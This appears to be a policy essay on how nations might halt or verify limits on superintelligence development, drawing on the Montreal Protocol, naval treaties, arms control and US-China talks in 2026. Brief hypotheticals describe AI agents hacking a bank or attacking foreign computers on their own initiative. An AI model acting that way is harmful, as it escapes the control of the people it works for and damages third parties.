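The countries that supply AI chips have already begun to organise. The United States launched Pax Silica, a group that protects technology supply chains, in December 2025. Ten members, including Japan and South Korea, promised in November 2026 to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The group looks like an early version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but without the rival superpower, China. The State Department said at the launch that the group wasn't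 meant to isolate anyone, but China's foreign ministry responded to the November declaration by criticising closed and exclusive groupings. Under the MIRI plan, the suppliers that now keep their best chips from China would have to treat it as a partner and refuse those chips to countries that didn't join.

### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

In 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. One reason is that members had to stop buying CFCs from nonmembers, then stop selling to them, and restrict imports of products containing the gases, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs but lost most of its customers.

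The earlier example of a treaty among 100 identical countries shows how much difference this makes. Restraint cost each country 10 and brought it only 4 in return, so a country gained 6 by staying out, and the treaty stopped at three members. Suppose now that members and outsiders can't trade with each other, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 0.3. If m of the other 99 countries have joined, a country can trade with those m by joining, or with the remaining 99 − m by staying out. Joining is worthwhile if

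0.3 × (m − (99 − m)) > 6

In the model, once 60 countries have joined, all the others want to follow and none wants to leave, but the first 60 need some other reason to join. Real countries differ in size, so a few large economies can count for dozens of small ones. The Montreal Protocol required only 11 ratifications to take effect, as long as those countries used two thirds of the world's CFCs. The United States and China are such large trading partners that they could, on their own, bring an AI agreement much of the way to the point where other countries want to join.

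The treaty also rewarded members. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the richer countries created a fund to pay for them to switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for this money. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

The MIRI draft uses similar rewards and penalties, but they may not work as well for AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so the treaty didn't require anyone to give up a powerful technology. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) points out that the major powers treat AI as a strategic asset. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would accept a few years without trade. In the example, if staying out is worth 40 instead of 6, a country stays out even if all 99 others join, because it loses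 only 29.7 from the trade ban. The trade clauses would therefore work on countries that want AI for ordinary economic reasons, but not on a government that believes it can win the race.

A few holdouts also did only limited harm to the ozone layer, since the damage depended on the total gas that everyone released. But the members of an AI agreement couldn't safely wait for the last capable country to change its mind.

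### Why smallpox needed every infected country

The worldwide eradication of smallpox was one of the most successful joint projects of the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967.

Yet the two superpowers could not have eradicated smallpox by themselves. Both had eliminated the disease at home, but it could still return from abroad. Around New Year 1960, a traveller from India started an outbreak in Moscow. In 1967 smallpox was still spreading in 31 countries, and vaccinators had to find the last chain of infection in each, including Ethiopia during a civil war. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. If Somalia had refused to take part, the disease could have returned to its neighbours and spread further.

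Smallpox eradication is the best precedent for the view that everybody must cooperate, but AI differs in who has to act. Any country could have smallpox, while very few can now build superintelligence. If AI became cheap enough to develop almost anywhere, the number of countries that had to cooperate would be closer to that in the smallpox campaign, and the job would be harder. Infected countries wanted to be rid of smallpox, and foreign donors helped to pay, whereas some governments want superintelligence. Eradication also let everyone stop vaccinating, but members of an AI halt would have to keep watching each other until somebody solved the safety problem.

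Cooperation against smallpox didn't end the rivalry either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, says the programme produced tons of the virus after the world had eradicated the disease.

### What other countries could withhold

The founders would need help from some middle powers, especially those that make chips. Those countries could therefore demand something in return or try to restrain the superpowers. Their most obvious source of leverage is the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory stop either superpower from expanding its computing power.

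An essay from Forethought, which researches the arrival of very advanced AI, describes how they might use this power. The essay predicts that American companies will build superintelligence and that this will enormously increase American power. It proposes that middle powers supply the United States with chips in return for guaranteed access to its best AI, and threaten to turn to China if Washington refuses. Later they could demand a slowdown, kill switches on American data centres, or a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack them.

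He admits that the last demand may be close to impossible. The promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently giving up military and political power to it. The threat to supply China isn't very credible either, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on the United States for protection, largely against China and North Korea. Carrying it out would also let China race faster.

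A deal that exchanges chips for access doesn't slow anyone down. Many proposals for middle powers have this limitation because they aim for a share of AI's benefits. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that they pool their money and develop advanced AI together. It counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024, and 13 from everybody else. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a partnership between India, France and Japan, modelled on Airbus, so that they could credibly threaten to switch suppliers. Such a club would protect its members well against bullying, but it would also create a third group of developers, which would work against a US-China halt.

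Other proposals would use middle powers' markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union should admit only AI products that have passed safety tests and independent audits. Losing all those customers would be expensive for a company, but the rules would apply only to models it wanted to sell there. It could still build a dangerous model and use it internally, for example to speed up its own research.

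Middle powers could also help make a US-China deal work. *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that when the great powers can't check each other's claims, technically capable countries that both sides trust could mediate and certify compliance.

### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Some campaigners want middle powers to act without waiting for the United States and China. In their plan, a treaty against superintelligence would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together could roughly meet both conditions.

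Treaty members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one, up to complete economic isolation. They would impose penalties together, so that a superpower couldn't direct all its retaliation at one country. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to self-defence. As more countries joined, staying out would become more expensive, as it did under the Montreal Protocol. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have little choice but to join too.

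An obvious objection is that the United States would persuade or pressure members to leave one at a time. It could offer one government lower tariffs, threaten another with the loss of military protection, and give a third early access to its best models. If a coalition of ten countries would fail without three of them, the United States would need to win over only three. The members would then face their own trust dilemma, because each would know this and would rather leave early with a good deal than be the last one facing American anger.

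Supporters of the plan concede the point and suggest heavy penalties for leaving. They also think no economic incentive would sway a government that truly expected superintelligence to destroy its country or put it permanently under American control. They may be right, but few governments expect either outcome today. Timing is another problem, because American or Chinese leaders might accept almost any economic loss to reach superintelligence if they thought it was only two to five years away.

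So far, middle powers have mostly behaved as the objection predicts. They had no framework of their own, so they joined the American one, Pax Silica. Brookings reports that Japan and South Korea joined early and that the European Union followed in June 2026, despite France's initial opposition. Chatham House warns that junior partners like these have few options if the superpower's priorities change.

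They have begun to organise on safety, though. In autumn 2026 Norway and Finland issued a joint call for control of the most advanced AI models, with the support of about 20 countries and the European Union. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, the two countries asked for risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as just a call to action and notes that Britain was missing. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this call and the American supply-chain declaration. They evidently don't feel they have to choose, but they haven't yet had to give up anything important under either document.

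### Would countries obey rules they had no say in?

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained in November that small states often have no voice in rules that affect them. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a switch to turn off the AI it buys. The article in IPS Journal makes a similar complaint about the UN Security Council's September meeting on AI. Apart from member countries' representatives, nobody from the global South spoke, and most of the invited speakers ran companies building the technology.

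Such critics would find plenty to object to in the MIRI draft. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both council members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, while a member such as Barbados could not. Any amendment the two agreed on would take effect for all members, and the others could only make recommendations. Even the NPT gives its members more say over amendments, since a majority of them must approve an amendment and it binds only the countries that ratify it. But the NPT lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to everybody else, whereas the MIRI draft bans superintelligence for its founders too. Other countries might resent the MIRI draft's ban less, as long as they believed the founders were obeying it.

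The nuclear record doesn't show that unfair rules make countries disobey. India has always called the NPT discriminatory and refused to sign it, but it also had a hostile, nuclear-armed China on its border, so the treaty's unfairness may not have been the deciding reason. More than 180 countries accepted the same unfair terms, partly because they didn't want their neighbours to have the bomb. They were also promised that they would get help with civilian nuclear power and that the great powers would eventually disarm, and many are angry that the great powers still haven't done so.

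Excluding a country probably matters more when the agreement needs its active help. A country without advanced chips can obey a training ban by doing nothing, however much it dislikes the founders. It takes more goodwill to search warehouses for smuggled chips, turn away a rich foreign laboratory or report its own scientists. A government that felt the rules were illegitimate could neglect these tasks without openly breaking the agreement. The founders would need the goodwill of the countries where smugglers and banned researchers would most like to go, and some of those countries are small.

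The refusal to sell chips would cause the most resentment. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official demanded fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries at the first summit of a new Chinese-led AI organisation. China has encouraged such demands. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that every country has the right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, according to Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*. China would have to retreat from this position, or interpret it very narrowly, before it could help deny chips to outsiders. The MIRI team's offer of supervised access to the coalition's computers might satisfy countries that want AI for medicine or farming, but not those that want to be independent of foreigners.

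### The worldwide track

The United Nations is working on AI with nearly all countries. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio says science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel also warned that governments that wait for clear evidence of a danger may get it too late to prevent the harm. The panel is the kind of shared expert body that Ord wanted, but it has no power over governments.

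The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva a few days later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI before. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says in an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 the year before and three in 2017.

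China says it wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, and China Daily (2026) quotes China's UN ambassador promising to consult other countries there on the major questions. But in July China also founded a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* reports that 29 states signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, but no member of the G7 group of rich democracies. Any sovereign state may join. WAICO offers training and development help, which may win China friends, but it has no system for raising money and no binding standards that would restrain anyone's AI.

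The article also explains why such an organisation appeals to many countries. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

The American government has opposed global rules. In September 2025 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Since then it has preferred agreements it leads, such as Pax Silica, and direct talks with Beijing. This makes a treaty that starts at the UN very unlikely for now, but the US and China could still make a deal that later spreads to other countries.

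On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mottley held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, including independent tests of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. Gill said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also wants about $3 billion to help poorer countries build AI capacity, but the summit's closing statement named no donors. His term ends in December, so someone else will have to carry out the plan.

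The UN can't make the leading powers stop, but it could prepare other countries to take part in an agreement if those powers ever made one. Many of these countries aren't ready. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer-security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team could sign a strict AI treaty and still not notice violations on its territory.

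## Would the major powers make a deal and keep it?

The United States and China have not agreed to slow down AI, and by the end of November 2026 neither government had offered to. If they changed their minds, each would need a way to catch the other cheating without giving away its own secrets. Great powers have kept arms limits for 13 to 31 years, mostly on weapons that were hard to hide.

### Why arms control is rare

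Governments that sign an arms agreement worry that the other side will cheat. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch cheating immediately, so neither side would have to trust the other. But governments seldom accept such inspections, even though their armed forces are expensive (about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016). *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is because inspectors also learn things that would help an attacker. For example, someone checking a base for banned missiles also sees how well the base is defended.

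In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost k to try to build a weapon. The attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state notices it with probability τ. Success is worth G to the cheat. The deal saves the two sides a total of S, because they avoid the cost of arming or fighting, and the watching state can offer up to that much as a reward for good behaviour. If we leave out the discount for later payoffs, the first state can be trusted when

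[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a power can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. It loses the reward even if the cheating succeeds, because the other power then finds out about the weapon.

A state has to watch its rival more closely if the rival could build the weapon faster. Suppose S is 10, G is 70, k is 1 and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The watching state then needs at least a 21% chance of noticing a failed attempt. If the chance of success doubles to 10% and nothing else changes, it needs at least a 56% chance.

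Spies and satellites are sometimes good enough. If they aren't, the first state has to let inspectors in, and the more they see, the more its rival would gain by attacking or starting to arm. Above some level of openness, the rival would rather do one of these than keep the deal. If that level is reached at a 40% chance of detection, the two states can make a deal in the 5% case, with inspections that catch between 21% and 40% of attempts. In the 10% case, no inspection is both thorough enough for the rival and safe enough for the first state.

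Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their most striking example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but he continued to obstruct inspections of his palaces and of the office that had hidden the weapons and also ran his personal security. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, so he had good reason to fear inspectors even with no weapons to hide. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

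The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. American negotiators had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised they couldn't accept these at home, where Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology. In the second round of talks, they proposed to monitor only one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the factory but wouldn't reveal how the permitted ones worked. Inspectors would miss some violations, but both sides thought they would catch enough.

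### What an inspector would learn in a data centre

Large data centres are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. The great powers had this problem with aircraft between the world wars. They limited battleships, which spies could count, but not air forces, because a factory that made passenger planes could quickly switch to bombers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that governments also don't want to limit the valuable civilian uses of such technologies.

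Inspectors might have to look at a company's code and its models' weights to find out what the chips are doing. A spy on the inspection team who copied the weights would give his country the rival's best AI. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the same data centres, so inspectors could also learn about their work. If two governments are each prepared to sabotage a dangerous AI project, each could use a plan of the other's buildings to choose where to strike.

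Even a simple count of chips could be sensitive. In 1932 the British navy opposed inspections because they might show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A count in China would show how many American chips smugglers had brought in and how far behind the country would be without them.

The United States would probably lose less from inspections than China, because private companies own most of its data centres and publish a good deal about them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for open societies than for secretive ones. They found that during the Cold War the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage, since the Soviet Union could learn so much without inspectors. The United States therefore pressed for inspections, while the Soviet Union resisted them. The United States and China could easily have the same dispute.

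How thorough the inspections must be also depends on how far AI has advanced when the two countries halt it. If superintelligence is still years away, a country that cheats needs years of secret work to gain much, and inspectors have many chances to notice. If it is very close, a few weeks of secret work may be enough, which is an argument for stopping early. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that inspectors can watch a state less closely if it is allowed a hundred nuclear bombs than if it is allowed none, because a few hidden bombs make less difference.

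### Ways to check an AI agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available verification methods. (Aaron Scher is also the first author of the MIRI draft treaty.) Scher and Thiergart assume that both governments want an agreement but either might spend billions of dollars secretly breaking it. Inspectors would have to find the chips and then check what they were being used for.

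Millions of AI chips already exist, and nobody has a complete record of where they are. Governments would have to declare their chips, let inspectors count them, and accept cameras to show that none were leaving. New advanced chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make them. Later, servers in known places could help locate a chip by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which would show roughly how far away it was. However, the chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could have another computer answer from somewhere else.

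The times in this table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024. They count from when work on a method starts, so they don't mean that the method is ready now.

| Method | What it could detect | Time or work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, checked by inspectors | Chips missing from a declared site | Less than a year |
| Shared monitoring of entrances and exits | Chips going in or out | Less than two years |
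| Chips that report their location | Chips that somebody has moved | Two to four years |
| Satellites | New data centres, chip factories and power stations | Less than a year |
| Keeping track of experts | Scientists working on a secret project | Less than a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Attempts to join the groups for a large training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
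| Repeating part of the declared work | False records of what chips did | A data centre that both sides trust |
| A secure processor sealed in a box with the AI chip | Forbidden work, or attempts to open the box | One to two years to develop, about one more to install |
| Testing models inside protected hardware | A developer submitting the wrong model for testing | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |
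| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything insiders know about | Programmes to protect and question them |

Analysts can easily find buildings in satellite images but struggle to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret sites.

Checking how people use the chips is harder. One approach is for a data centre to account for enough of its chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were available) that too few are left for a banned training run. The figures in the MIRI draft suggest how complete the accounts must be. If 16 H100 chips perform 10²² calculations in a week, a banned run of 10²⁴ takes about 270,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so it would have to account for more than 96% of them. With 100,000 chips, it would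 have to account for 99.6%. Developers might also spread one training run over several sites, each with only a small gap in its records.

Inspectors could check the records by repeating part of the declared work in another data centre, but both governments would have to trust that data centre with some of their most valuable code. Inspectors could instead measure how much electricity the chips used, but a government willing to train its model 20% more slowly might be able to make the training look like ordinary use.

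Limiting the speed of connections between chips avoids some of these problems. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions in text exchange very little with the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras in place without seeing the code. This is the closest AI equivalent of the sensor at the missile factory. But the speed limit would also make some harmless work with images and video impractical, and it might fail if developers found ways to train with less communication.

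The sealed processor could also compare the contents of a chip's memory with the official records, or control which other chips that chip communicated with. But each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't built in a secret way around it.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably check compliance with many kinds of agreement, even soon, if they were willing to let foreigners into their data centres. Most of the less intrusive methods need years of research first. An early agreement would therefore depend on the inspections that reveal the most secrets, and governments that wanted a less intrusive agreement later would have to start funding the research now.

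The major powers could also use neutral inspectors, who would report only whether a country was complying. In principle, this removes the conflict between openness and security. But the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, and China would remember that.

### Five navies

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The powers scrapped many ships, including some they hadn't finished, and mostly stopped building battleships for years. They needed no inspectors. British admirals were confident they would soon hear about any battleship another country was building, which would take years to finish.

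The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers. The navies therefore competed in building cruisers, many of them right at the 10,000-ton limit. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a remedy. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well.

The same thing could happen to an agreement that limited only the size of training runs. Companies would shift their effort to improving models after the main training, or to giving them more computing power when they are used. Scher and Thiergart already expect more of the danger to come from these activities, and think the size of a training run will become a worse guide to risk.

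Japan ended the naval limits. Many of its officers resented having to accept a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States, and their view gained influence as the armed forces gained power in Tokyo. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. In 1937 Japan began to build the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, behind screens that kept foreigners from seeing its size.

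This is fairly good evidence that a deal among a few powers can work. Five countries were enough because no other country could build a large battle fleet, and no outsider wrecked the agreement. But it lasted only as long as all five governments were willing to accept it.

### A secret programme of biological weapons

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official text of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time it opened for signature, Soviet leaders were planning a large expansion of their biological weapons work. Over the following years they built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed thousands of scientists.

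In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited the programme.

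A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a treaty like this isn't enough to stop a state that is strongly tempted to cheat. The American government could accept that risk because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and didn't think it needed them, but neither government would be as willing to accept the risk of a rival secretly building superintelligence.

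The Soviet Union could get away with cheating, but it may also have cheated because its officials suspected the Americans of doing the same. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat mentioned earlier, has said he believed the United States was secretly making biological weapons until he toured American sites in 1991. If his colleagues thought the same, better inspections in the United States might have removed one of their reasons for breaking the convention. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but they quarrelled over access to military laboratories and private companies, and the visits stopped after a few years.

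Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing, among other methods, to work well, and a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. But he left about 16 years after work at Biopreparat began, and an AI agreement would need somebody to speak up within months.

### Nuclear limits from SALT to New START

American and Soviet negotiators discussed a freeze on nuclear missiles in 1964 but failed to agree, partly because neither side could check the other well enough. By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos, and the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I). According to Coe and Vaynman, they could sign it because they no longer needed inspectors. They signed the INF Treaty in 1987 and the first treaty requiring deep cuts in long-range weapons in 1991. Their combined stockpile has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads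 in 1986 to between 10,000 and 11,000 now.

The last of these agreements was New START, which came into force in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's exchange of information, according to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, an analysis of the war's effect on these agreements. Russia said it would still observe the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

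Several of these agreements ended partly because of countries outside them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it had to defend itself against smaller hostile states. In 2019 it left the INF Treaty. Its main complaint was that Russia had built a banned missile, but American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, could build as many as it liked. President Trump has since wanted China to join any new nuclear limits, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

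Two powers were enough for these agreements while all the other arsenals were small. As those arsenals grew, Washington became less willing to stay bound by the agreements. A US-China AI deal would face the same problem, and much sooner if other countries needed only a few years to catch up.

### How long would an AI deal have to last?

The Washington limits were in force for about 13 years, New START for 15, the missile defence treaty for 30 and the INF Treaty for 31. Each lasted much longer than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. MIRI thinks a halt may have to last decades, and only the two longest treaties came close to that.

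The limits lasted when violations were visible and slow to bring an advantage, and when every member still preferred the agreement to a new race. They failed after a government changed its aims or an outsider became too strong to ignore. Better inspections can help detect hidden violations, but they couldn't have kept Japan in the naval treaty. New START's inspections stopped several years before its limits ended, but as far as anyone knows, both governments stayed within the limits during that time. They could do so because each still had satellites and enough warheads to remain secure despite a little cheating.

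Countries would have less time to respond if one of them left an AI halt. A country that left the Washington naval treaty had to spend years building ships before it was much stronger at sea, and the others could build more in the meantime. A government that left an AI halt could start training the next day if it still had the chips. This is why the MIRI draft requires a country to disable its large clusters or hand them over before it leaves, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China do that.

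### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California that their officials should discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. They left without a joint statement or a date for another meeting.

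When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This had been US policy since 2022, so Biden gave up nothing, and neither side proposed a way to check that the other was complying.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate statements, which are almost identical except that the US calls the technology "super intelligence" and China still calls it AI.

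Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz reports that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents attacked Chinese computers on their own initiative, American officials could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack.

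A channel like this works only while both governments are willing to talk. The Chinese and American militaries have had an agreement since 1998 to hold talks on preventing accidents at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that these talks stopped in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024. The two countries would most need an AI channel during a crisis of that kind.

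### The Shenzhen meetings

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met again, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

The understanding goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but almost everything known about it comes from Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included it in any written statement after the talks. China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it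 under human control. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

Nobody has said what would count as a major military action, or how closely a person would have to review it. A commander might have to examine each target, or only approve a whole operation that AI had planned. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommended.

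TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely difficult, because inspectors would have to study the other side's command systems to find out whether a person had really made a decision. Any government would be very reluctant to show those systems to a rival.

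The understanding could still prevent a war that began with a software error. But it covers how armies use AI, not how fast companies improve it, so the United States and China could both obey it while racing to superintelligence.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. The three leaders declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and that countries must never fight one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that they promised to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Nine months after New START expired, the three countries with the most nuclear weapons had agreed on no new limits. Yet nuclear negotiators have more than 50 years of experience with such treaties and know how to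 count warheads, advantages that negotiators of an AI treaty would lack at the start.

### New chip controls on the same day

The American government put new restrictions on AI chips into force on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The rule stops Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by renting American chips in other countries, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS 2026). BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule or directed its drafting. The Treasury Secretary, Bessent, announced the military understanding with China.

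The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. American officials think smugglers are especially likely to use these countries.

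These controls are meant to keep China behind. They don't limit what American companies may build, and they would make a poor safety rule for China too. According to the figures in the MIRI draft, 750 H100s could exceed its limit on training runs in about 15 days.

They may also make a deal harder to reach. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week and that the two countries' trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to demand even stricter controls. If Chinese leaders believe that Washington will restrict China's access to chips whatever they do, they have less reason to show restraint in return.

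On the other hand, the rule could establish record-keeping that would help an AI agreement trace chips. Data centres that want American chips will have to find out who really owns their customers, and exporters will have to keep records of those checks. An agreement would need similar records. The American government could also offer to relax the controls as part of a deal, much as members of the MIRI coalition would get access to chips that outsiders couldn't buy. But it can't both offer to relax the controls and rely on them to stay ahead permanently.

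### How far is this from a deal not to race?

The two governments are very far from a deal. A deal would have to limit something that makes AI more capable, and nothing they have announced does that.

| What a deal not to race would need | What the two governments had announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A limit on developing more capable AI | Nothing |
| A text that both accept | Matching statements on talks and an incident channel; no text on military AI |
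| A way to check | Nothing |
| A response to cheating | Nothing |
| A place to negotiate | A dialogue on risks and benefits |
| A plan for other countries that could build dangerous AI | Nothing |

None of the reports on the Shenzhen meetings cited here says whether officials held the round of the dialogue that was due by November.

Trump and Xi both talk about safety, but neither has offered to slow down. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi want "moderate regulations" and that he would oppose any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Trump also repeated that whoever wins in AI wins. Bessent explained the American position most clearly. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence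 against dangerous Chinese models. This fear turns competition into an arms race. Xi has asked for safeguards and human control, which a government can support while developing AI as fast as it can.

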